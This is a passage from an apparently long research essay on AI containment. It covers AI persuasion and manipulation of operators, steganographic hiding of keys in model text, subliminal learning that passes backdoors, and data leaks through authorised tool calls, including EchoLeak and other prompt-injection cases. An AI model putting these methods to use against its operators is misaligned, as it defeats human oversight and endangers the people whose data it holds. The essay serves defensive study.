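Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would limit an AI that had to keep an operator persuaded for a long time, but it offers less protection when the decision takes a minute, such as plugging in a network cable. Requiring operators to wait overnight might help, but the researchers did not measure how much of the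 effect remains after one night.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with that of humans who earned money for succeeding. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, so they had a financial reason to resist being misled. Their partner, either Claude or a human, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

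People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 55.1% on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, so a general warning did not fully protect them.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance fell by about one percentage point with each question, and most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had remained confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, compliance was 60.5% instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders suffered no comparable loss. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline.

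This suggests that operators could learn to distrust a manipulative AI, but Claude had to argue for wrong answers about half the time, which gave people many chances to notice. A contained AI could give accurate answers for months and mislead its operator only once, so the operator would have no earlier lie to learn from.

### Does the AI need to know its target?

Laboratories could try to protect operators by withholding personal details from the AI, but the evidence on how much this would help is mixed. In one of the warden study's two adversarial conversations, the AI received the person's personality profile and their answers about their experience with programming, chatbots and investing. The profiles made no significant difference in any scenario. The apparent effects ranged from a 20-point gain to a 19-point loss, so the study may have been too small to detect a real effect, although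 the much larger simulations also found none.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model can work out what will convince a particular listener. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well.

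With human targets, however, o3 persuaded better than humans did, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see the target's knowledge and preferences. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric without working out what they believe. Keeping operators' personal details from an AI is still sensible, but it may not make the AI much less persuasive in general. o3 is also a 2025 model, and newer ones may be better at questioning people.

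Researching the target does seem to help with phishing. Wachowiak and colleagues cite work by Heiding and others showing that language models can profile people from online data and write effective phishing emails. Such emails mainly endanger outsiders, since an operator knows the sender is an AI, but an agent with email access could reach those outsiders.

### What people do with permission requests

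Most people who approve an AI's actions are programmers using coding agents, not operators trying to contain an AI. The agents keep stopping to ask permission to edit a file or run a command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people are reluctant to admit it. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

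About three quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These habits are more useful against an agent that openly asks for something alarming than against one that makes a harmful action look like part of the job, because two of the main things that reassured people were a request that fitted the task and an agent they had come to trust.

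In the survey, 82.2% of respondents also said they were more likely to grant a request if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a deleted file inside the sandbox, but a mistake when the request is to send an email or publish code. Strong isolation could therefore make breaches through permitted output more likely, because operators may approve that output less carefully.

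Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. This rate alone can't show whether users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A user who refused all ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones would approve 930. A user who refused 7% at random, without reading them, would also approve about 930, including about nine of the harmful ones.

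A better measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse. An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some of the agent's actions went beyond what it should have done. People explicitly approved most of those actions. Letting them write their own rules in advance blocked even fewer of the actions, partly because they set most of the rules to "ask me" and so still had to decide while they were busy.

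Habit may also weaken code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared individual reviewers' early and later decisions on pull requests written by AI agents. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The changes stayed about the same size, and approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think that growing workload and habit explain this pattern better than justified trust alone. But they were observing real projects, so they could not hold everything else constant. Reviewers also still withheld approval from most of the agents' changes.

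The AI does not need to be persuasive, because an operator who has approved 200 harmless requests this week may approve the next one without reading the AI's explanation.

### Would an AI try?

All of the persuasion experiments gave the AI a goal that involved changing somebody's mind. They therefore measured capability, which is how well a system can persuade when it tries, but not propensity, which is how often it tries when nobody has asked it to. An AI's skill at persuasion doesn't determine how often it will try to use that skill against its operators.

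*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring propensity. In this Google DeepMind study, which had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Gemini 3 Pro talked to people about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers gave the model a secret side to argue for. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not ask for these tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

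In the conversations about public policy, the researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. The model used these tactics in 30.3% of its responses when it was told to and in 8.8% when it was not. The lower figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring unprompted manipulation, but the model still had an assigned covert goal.

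More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. On health, the version instructed to manipulate was better at reversing people's preferences. Participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

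A monitor that counts threats and appeals to guilt would therefore be bad at predicting which conversations might change an operator's mind. Together with the debaters' results, this suggests that a long list of plausible claims, some of them false, is at least as dangerous to an operator as obvious emotional pressure.

Earlier tests suggest that many developers' models can persuade and manipulate people. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most of the models it tested in its middle "yellow" zone for persuasion and manipulation because they could effectively influence people. Evidence that a model will deceive people without being told to comes mainly from incidents such as AISI's.

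Propensity determines whether a safeguard like the warden is worth its cost. Suppose a fraction *q* of an operator's conversations are with an AI that is trying to manipulate them. Using the results from human participants, a warden prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it breaks even when:

35*q* = 8.6(1 − *q*)

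This gives a *q* of about 20%. If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, the warden does more harm than good on this measure. But the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If wrongly granting access is 100 times as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the warden is worth having even when only about one conversation in 400 is manipulative. A laboratory guarding a dangerous model could justify a warden that often refuses access wrongly, while the same warden would only annoy the users of a shopping assistant.

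An outsider can also supply the goal through prompt injection, and the agent may then use its full persuasive ability on its own operator. In that case, a developer who has tested the model only without such instructions will have underestimated the risk.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

An AI that moves opinions on public policy by 13 points may not be able to get a trained operator to break a rule. Whether a shift of that size is enough depends on how close the operator already was to giving in. In a hypothetical example, operators rate from 0 to 100 how justified it would be to connect a sealed machine to the internet. Their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, and any operator whose rating exceeds 80 connects the machine.

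| | Would connect the machine | At least one of 100 operators would |
|---|---|---|
| Before any persuasion | 0.04% | 4% |
| After a 13-point shift | 0.7% | 50% |

The AI would fail with more than 99% of operators, but it would have about an even chance of persuading at least one out of 100. If operators needed a rating of only 50 to connect the machine, the same shift would raise the share who connected it from 9% to 32%. Estimating how often operators would break the rule therefore requires some idea of how strongly they hold to it, as well as the size of the average shift. The example also assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, but a firm rule might make some operators immune.

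Several differences suggest that operators would resist better than the participants did. Participants broke no rule by changing their minds about a policy or picking a different fund, and, as in the AI-box games, they could expect no terrible consequences from giving in. An operator may lose their job for breaking a security rule, and may have had training on the tactics an AI would use. People also don't always act on their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated.

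Other differences make the operator's position worse. Most of these conversations were short and between strangers, while an operator may work with the same AI every day, come to depend on it and be unable to check many of its claims. Knowing that it is an AI may not help the operator much, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

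The AI also may not need the operator to knowingly break a rule. A request for access to the home directory can look like an ordinary step in setting up a project, and the people who granted it in the warden study could think they were following the agent's instructions. The permission surveys and Yan's experiment are more relevant to that kind of request than the debates about public policy, and their results are more worrying.

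### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested trained operators who had real authority over a boundary and a clear rule about when to open it. In a good test, researchers would recruit people who already do such work, train them on the rule and let them use the AI for several weeks on ordinary tasks. Without warning, the AI would then ask for something the rule forbids, such as an internet connection. The researchers would record whether the operator granted it, having made sure that the connection could not reach the internet.

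The researchers could measure the AI's ability to persuade operators separately from its tendency to try by giving it different instructions in different groups. In one group, they would tell it to obtain the connection using any argument. In another, they would give it a difficult task that the connection would make easier, without telling it to persuade anybody, and count how often it tried to. Some operators should also face a real emergency in which the rule permits a connection. Otherwise an operator who refused every request would get a perfect score, even though refusing could leave a real fault unrepaired at the laboratory with the water pumps.

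Further groups could test defences, such as a warden, a compulsory overnight delay or a second person who must approve the connection without reading the AI's argument. Companies already send their own staff simulated phishing messages, so unannounced tests would not be new. Operators could agree to take part without knowing when the test would come.

Such a trial would need many people if operators rarely gave in. By the rule of three, 300 operators would all have to refuse before researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would give in. Few laboratories have that many people with the authority to open a boundary. Testing 30 operators ten times each would not give the same confidence, because people who had caught one attempt would be watching for the next. Several laboratories would probably have to pool their staff, using the same rule and the same AI.

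## How much can be hidden in output that looks ordinary?

A contained AI that can hide a message in its output doesn't have to persuade its operator of anything. The choice of words in two pages of ordinary prose can encode an encryption key, and in theory the key can be hidden so well that no examination of the text would reveal it. But the AI also needs access to the secret information, a reader outside the boundary, and an encoding method they both know. Operators can often control these more easily than they can control wording.

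### Letters the warden reads

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gives the classic statement of the problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden who reads everything they send. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds in its retelling that the warden will stop the exchange and punish them if anything looks suspicious. Encryption doesn't help, because ciphertext is itself suspicious, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in a letter that the warden is willing to deliver.

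In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons restated his result about letters that carry an authenticator, a string of bits that lets the recipient check who wrote them. If the authenticator has *r* bits, the prisoners can use *l* of them for a hidden message and leave *r* − *l* for checking the author, without altering the visible letter. With 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing a valid authenticator. If the prisoners use ten of those bits for the escape plan, the forger's chance rises to about one in 1,000, which they may well accept. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the authenticator.

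The idea came from arms control. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme would have used messages with digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could also carry hidden bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, so even a leak that small could have revealed a missile's location to an attacker.

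Some readers doubt parts of this story. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency thought the channel would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. Simmons also wrote his account 20 years after the discovery, with illustrations based on notes he no longer understood. The mathematical result doesn't depend on the history, and an AI operator, like the negotiators, wants certain information to cross a boundary and nothing else.

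### What undetectable means

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. She sees a text and has to decide whether it came from an ordinary writer or from somebody hiding a message. Cachin measured how well any warden could do this by the relative entropy between the two sources:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

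Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary writer produces the text *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the hiding method produces it, and the sum covers every possible text. If *D* is zero, each text is equally likely with or without a hidden message. Reading the text then gives the warden no evidence of whether it hides a message, whatever her skill or computing power.

Suppose an employee normally ends 80% of his emails with "Regards" and 20% with "Best wishes". He then starts using the sign-off to send one secret bit per email. His bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so each sign-off now appears half the time. The relative entropy between his normal and new sign-offs is 0.28 bits per email. His employer could learn almost nothing from one email, but in 100 emails "Best wishes" would appear about 50 times instead of 20. A monitor that raised the alarm at 35 would be wrong for fewer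 than one in 1,000 such batches, whether or not the emails carried secret bits. A scheme that is safe for one message can therefore be detected after months of use.

The measure compares a text's source with whatever counts as ordinary, so a monitor couldn't use it without knowing how this employee usually signed his emails. Operators of an AI can establish what is ordinary more easily, because they can run the model many times on similar tasks without showing it a secret and record its output. Even then, a changed pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as a new kind of task.

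### How many bits fit

A choice among 16 equally natural phrasings carries four bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Thirty-two such choices carry 128 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. Two pages of prose usually contain more than 32 sentences, and many sentences can be written in at least 16 acceptable ways by varying the word order and swapping a few synonyms.

Real phrasings are rarely equally natural, and this reduces the capacity. If a writer would use one version half the time and the other 15 equally often otherwise, the choice has an entropy (its average unpredictability) of about 2.95 bits, and the key needs 44 choices. *D* can stay at zero only if the sender uses each version as often as an ordinary writer would. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a scheme that does this. Its capacity approaches the entropy of the ordinary text, which is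 the most any such scheme can achieve. Predictable output can therefore hide very little, and a status report that always uses the same words for the same facts leaves no choice of wording in which to hide anything.

The table shows what different secrets would need at four bits per choice.

| Secret | Size in bits | Choices among 16 phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 | 1 |
| One silo out of 1,000 | 10 | 3 |
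| A random 12-character password | 79 | 20 |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 32 |
| A 512-bit key | 512 | 128 |
| A one-megabyte file | 8 million | 2 million |

Hiding data in ordinary-looking text is a slow way to steal a large file, but it works well for a short secret such as the file's password. Millen made a similar point about covert channels. US government guidance suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high leak rate, but he noted that a 512-bit encryption key would not stay secret for long even at one bit per second, which is fast enough to leak the whole key in under nine minutes.

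Pictures can hold much more. A sender who uses the lowest two bits of every pixel, as in Millen's standard example, can hide about three megabytes in a 12-megapixel photograph, enough for a set of engineering documents.

### A secret, a convention and a reader

A hidden message needs more than capacity. To exploit a covert channel, Millen noted, a planted program must also find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period to a cooperating receiver, without setting off alarms in the system's logs. For years nobody would say publicly whether an attacker had ever managed this. Millen reports that Bob Morris eventually answered with a single "Yes" at a workshop.

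A human insider can often meet all these needs alone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged With Theft of Trade Secrets* (2018), an engineer at General Electric was alleged in a criminal complaint to have hidden files about the company's turbine technology inside a digital picture of a sunset and emailed the picture to himself. Email was a permitted channel, and a colleague who opened the attachment would have seen a sunset. The engineer already had the files, and because he was both sender and receiver, he didn't need to agree on a convention with anyone.

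Infosecurity Magazine's *GE Engineer Charged for Novel Data Theft* reports that General Electric had noticed the engineer copying thousands of files to a USB stick, and that investigators had questioned him. Copying that many files is easier to notice than an altered image of a sunset. The equivalent check on an AI would be to compare a log of the files it opened with the files its task required.

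A contained AI would usually find the other two requirements harder to meet than the engineer did. In the standard theory, sender and receiver share a secret key exchanged beforehand over a secure channel, which a sealed model doesn't have. Two copies of the same model might settle on the same convention without communicating, because they reason alike. But the operator also has a copy and can ask it to look for a message, although this works only if the copy answers honestly.

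The receiver is the requirement operators are most likely to overlook. A report that one engineer reads and then deletes has few possible receivers, while anyone can read a summary on a public web page. A later run of the same model could also be the receiver, if the operator lets it read notes from earlier runs. AISI's agents communicated this way through GitHub, though they didn't hide their notes.

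Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that three current language models could all hide short messages in otherwise ordinary answers when told to, but differed enormously in how well they could read the hidden messages. The researchers supplied both the message and the convention for hiding it, so these results don't show whether a model would do this unprompted.

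### Perfect hiding in a language model's text

For most kinds of text, nobody knows the exact probabilities in Cachin's formula. Text from a language model is an exception. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one at random. A sender with access to these probabilities can therefore aim for a relative entropy of exactly zero.

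In the sign-off example, the employee first encrypts his message, which makes it look like random data, and splits it into symbols that each take one of five equally likely values. He writes "Regards" for four of the values and "Best wishes" for the fifth. The sign-offs now appear 80% and 20% of the time, exactly as before, so no one can detect the message by counting them. The receiver learns the exact value from "Best wishes" but can only narrow it to four from "Regards". Each email carries 0.72 bits on average, so becoming undetectable reduces the employee's capacity by about a quarter from the careless version's one bit.

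Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a coupling. It links two random quantities, here the encrypted message and the text, without changing the probabilities of either. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that a hiding method has a relative entropy of zero if and only if it works by a coupling. They also proved that such a method carries the most information when the coupling has the lowest possible entropy, meaning the text leaves as little doubt as possible about the message.

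Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then used their method to hide random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and of models that generate speech and images. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, while the values for three earlier methods were generally many orders of magnitude higher. They concluded that statistical detection may have little value in Cachin's setting.

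Their method makes some errors and needs too much computation for a model with a full-sized vocabulary, according to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026). But Yan and colleagues now list four methods with a relative entropy of zero, and the newer ones tend to need less computation. Detection has progressed more slowly, and most of the 60 detection methods in their survey have not yet been adapted to large language models.

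A perfect scheme for hiding messages replaces the random draw of each token with a draw that depends on the secret message, so whoever runs the scheme has to control the draw. In a normal deployment, the operator's software controls it, so the existence of such schemes doesn't mean that a contained model can already send undetectable messages at will. The model can still favour certain words by changing their probabilities, but this in principle leaves a statistical trace. An agent that can run its own programs and choose which text to send has more freedom than a model that only answers questions.

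The guarantee also covers only the text. When the University of Oxford announced the work, it warned that users would still have to be careful, because someone might find the steganography program on their phone. An AI agent is likely to leave more evidence than a phone does. Its operator may have a record of its reasoning, every command it ran and every file it opened. A hidden message that is undetectable in the text could still be obvious from those records.

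### Traits that pass through training data

Unlike the schemes above, subliminal learning does not require anyone to choose a message or read it. In this effect, first shown by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that has no apparent connection with the trait.

In the experiment Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was computer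 code or written reasoning.

A liking for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have used this method to pass on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. This matters for containment because developers often train new models on the output of existing ones. A laboratory might keep a suspect model in a sandbox, check every page it writes and then train a model for release on those pages. The new model would be an unrecognised receiver of any hidden traits the pages carried, even if the sandboxed model did not intend to pass them on.

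Cloud and colleagues found that the effect was limited to cases where teacher and student shared a base model, the common starting point from which developers had adapted both. Their mathematical explanation relies on the two models starting from the same internal settings. When they do, a student that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to change its settings in the same direction as the teacher's had changed, even if those outputs are unrelated to what the teacher had learned. This explanation does not apply to a student that starts from different settings.

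Later work has made the limit less clear. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between identical models. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was too small or too large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions the student had seen in training.

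Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Working with small models, they produced the effect without LoRA. They also found it between models that had different starting settings and different training data, and even between models with different designs. In one family of models, 97% of students trained on numbers from an identical model ended up preferring the animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting settings and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students passed that test, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

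For number lists, the effect seems to be stronger between related models, but it can still occur between unrelated ones. A laboratory that trains a model on an unrelated model's text probably faces a much smaller risk, but a few unrelated pairs showed large effects, including one increase of 61 points. The strongest results between unrelated models often came after enough training to damage the students' general language ability.

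Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for related models, however, when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each token instead of from finished text. In this setup, a preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Training another model on a contained model's probabilities gives the contained model a wider channel than training on its text alone.

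The number lists had no visible sign of an animal, but they were detectable in Cachin's sense. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number and built new lists at random with the same frequencies. In three small models, training on these lists produced 40–92% of the original effect. The teacher's preference had therefore changed how often it chose each number. Comparing its lists with those from an unmodified model could reveal this change, but working out that the change meant "cats" would be much harder.

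### What rewording can and cannot remove

Operators can have a second program reword all output before it leaves, which destroys any message hidden in the choice of phrasing. This breaks the assumption, shared by Cachin and by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, that the text reaches the receiver unaltered.

Suppose the program leaves half the sentences unchanged and gives each of the others a phrasing picked at random from the 16. The receiver sees the sender's choice about 53% of the time and can't tell which sentences changed. The capacity of each sentence falls from four bits to about 1.2, so the 128-bit key needs about 110 sentences instead of 32. If the program picked every phrasing at random, the phrasing would carry no information.

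The calculation also shows why partial rewording may not stop the key from getting out. In a longer report, a sender can add enough repetition for the receiver to correct the errors that rewording causes. Yan and colleagues treat this robustness as a standard goal in the field and describe methods meant to survive the substitution, deletion or insertion of words.

Even complete rewording has to preserve the output's meaning, which can also carry hidden information. If four repairs to a water pump would work equally well, the AI's choice of which to recommend can convey two bits in any wording. A list of five equally likely causes has 120 possible orders, which is nearly seven bits, and a rewording program may leave the order unchanged. Hidden information is even harder to remove from exact figures. The cents in Lampson's bill would stay the same if the sentences around them were reworded,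 and an operator could remove them only by rounding the amount.

Shuffling training data is the closest equivalent to rewording it. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud's team found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced subliminal learning in one of OpenAI's smaller models, because the trait depended on the order. But Tang's team built lists at random, which also removed the original order, and most of the effect survived in some models. An operator who finds that shuffling works on one model therefore cannot safely assume that it will work on another.

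The system that rewords the AI's output can also make mistakes. If it turns "close the valve before restarting the pump" into "restart the pump and close the valve", it may remove a hidden message, but it introduces a dangerous instruction. Code is particularly difficult to reword, because renaming variables and rearranging lines must not change what the code does, so any harmful behaviour the AI put there remains.

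## How do data and code leave through authorised tool calls?

Software often acts on a tool-using agent's output before a person looks at it, so the agent has nobody to persuade and no need to hide anything. Data can leave in a request that every access rule allows, and code written inside a sandbox can later run outside it with someone else's permissions. In most of the documented leaks, an outsider had hijacked the agent. These cases are good evidence that this route works, but weak evidence that an agent would use it on its own.

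### The path of a single tool call

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has to ask a supplier about a late delivery. The language model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request that names a tool, "send email", and gives the recipient, subject and body. A separate program outside the sandbox checks that the agent may use the email tool and that the recipient is on the firm's list of suppliers. The program then adds the firm's access key, which the model may never have seen, and passes the message to the mail server. The server checks the key and sends the email. The program returns a line of text to the model confirming this, and the model continues its task.

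The model never opened a network connection. Anyone watching the sandbox would see it pass on a permitted type of request, and the firm's network logs would show its own program contacting its own mail server. The checks cover only the tool, the recipient and the key, so their results would be the same if the email also contained the prices a rival supplier had quoted. The supplier would receive those prices from the firm's real address, with the firm's authority.

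Some tools that are not meant for sending data can still send it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass on stolen information, even if it only loads an image. The server's owner receives the full web address requested, including anything the agent has added to the end of it.

### A deputy with two masters

The security problem behind many of these leaks is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, kept statistics on how people used it. Staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could update the statistics file, but the directory also held the company's billing records.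 Customers could choose the file for optional debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

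Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing records would not have a capability for them.

An AI assistant that reads email is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with its user's authority but also reads text from anyone who writes to that user, and prompt injection exploits this combination. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from the company's settings, but Willison explains that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably identify who an instruction came from.

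Capabilities would still limit the damage. An assistant asked to summarise one email conversation could receive access to only that conversation. But an assistant that answers suppliers' questions from the firm's files needs both the files and the email account, so a supplier who hijacks it can use both.

### What a list of approved destinations leaves open

Operators often rely on egress control, which limits what may leave a network, where it may go and in what volume. The simplest version is a list of approved addresses. EchoLeak, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how data can get past such a list.

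*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which an outsider only had to email an employee instructions worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with internal files and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted the address automatically, without the employee clicking on anything.

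The attack evaded Microsoft's filters for injected instructions and for external links. Microsoft had also restricted which sites the display program could load content from. But one approved site belonged to Microsoft's Teams service, which would fetch pages from other sites on request, and it relayed the data to the outsider's server.

Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The CVE catalogue lists EchoLeak as a flaw in Copilot, not in a sandbox. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its rating in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

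The Next Web reports that after this fix, the security company Varonis found another chain of flaws, in Copilot's search function, that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. The victim had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft gave this chain its own CVE entry in June 2026.

Data can also reach an outsider without leaving the services of the company that runs the assistant. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes research by Miggo Security in which an outsider sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about their schedule, Gemini gave a harmless answer but also created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings. Under many companies' calendar settings, the outsider could read that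 event. An approved list containing only Google Calendar would have allowed this, because creating events is a normal use of a calendar. Google has since fixed the flaw.

A service meant only for downloads can also carry messages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research demonstrated this on the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. The containers had no direct internet access and could not contact containers belonging to other accounts, but they could all fetch software from one internal package service. That service let any container attach notes to stored items, and every other container could read those notes.

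The researchers used the notes as a "shared clipboard". A prompt told the victim's agent to check the notes, where it found further instructions. It then read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the contents for the attacker's session to collect. OpenAI has shut down that package service. OpenAI's own agents had used a package repository as a message board before the Hugging Face attack, so this was at least the second time that a software repository had carried messages between containers.

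An agent that can open only a fixed list of exact web addresses can still leak data through its choice of which to open. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from altering addresses so that it could not add data to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo, of the security company Radware, got round this by supplying a set of fixed addresses and encoding the data in the choice among them. OpenAI fixed this flaw in December 2025. Lampson's service similarly encoded data in the cents on a bill. An agent that may open any of 64 fixed pages can convey six bits with each visit, so 22 visits are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

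For each approved destination, an operator needs to know what the agent can leave there and who else can read it. A public code-hosting site is a very risky destination because it is designed to let strangers upload files and comment on them.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent becomes easy to exploit when it has what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of data theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to receive the data.

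The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because operators can miss one of the three. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot could not send email on its own, so a designer might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

Untrusted content can also come from a trusted supplier. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool received error messages instructing AI agents to provide the user's login name, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions. The connection had a valid certificate. The company confirmed that it had sent the messages to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. But a rule that treated replies from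 the user's cloud provider as safe would have let these instructions through.

Vendors sell filters that are supposed to recognise injected instructions, often claiming to catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that "a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. A persistent attacker can do better than that by learning from each failure. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

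### Would an agent do this without being hijacked?

In the leaks described so far, an outsider supplied the goal, usually a researcher giving a demonstration. These demonstrations prove that an agent can leak data using only its ordinary tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on ChatGPT's research agent, succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests. But those tests measured how often the agent followed an attacker's instructions, not how often it would send out private data unprompted.

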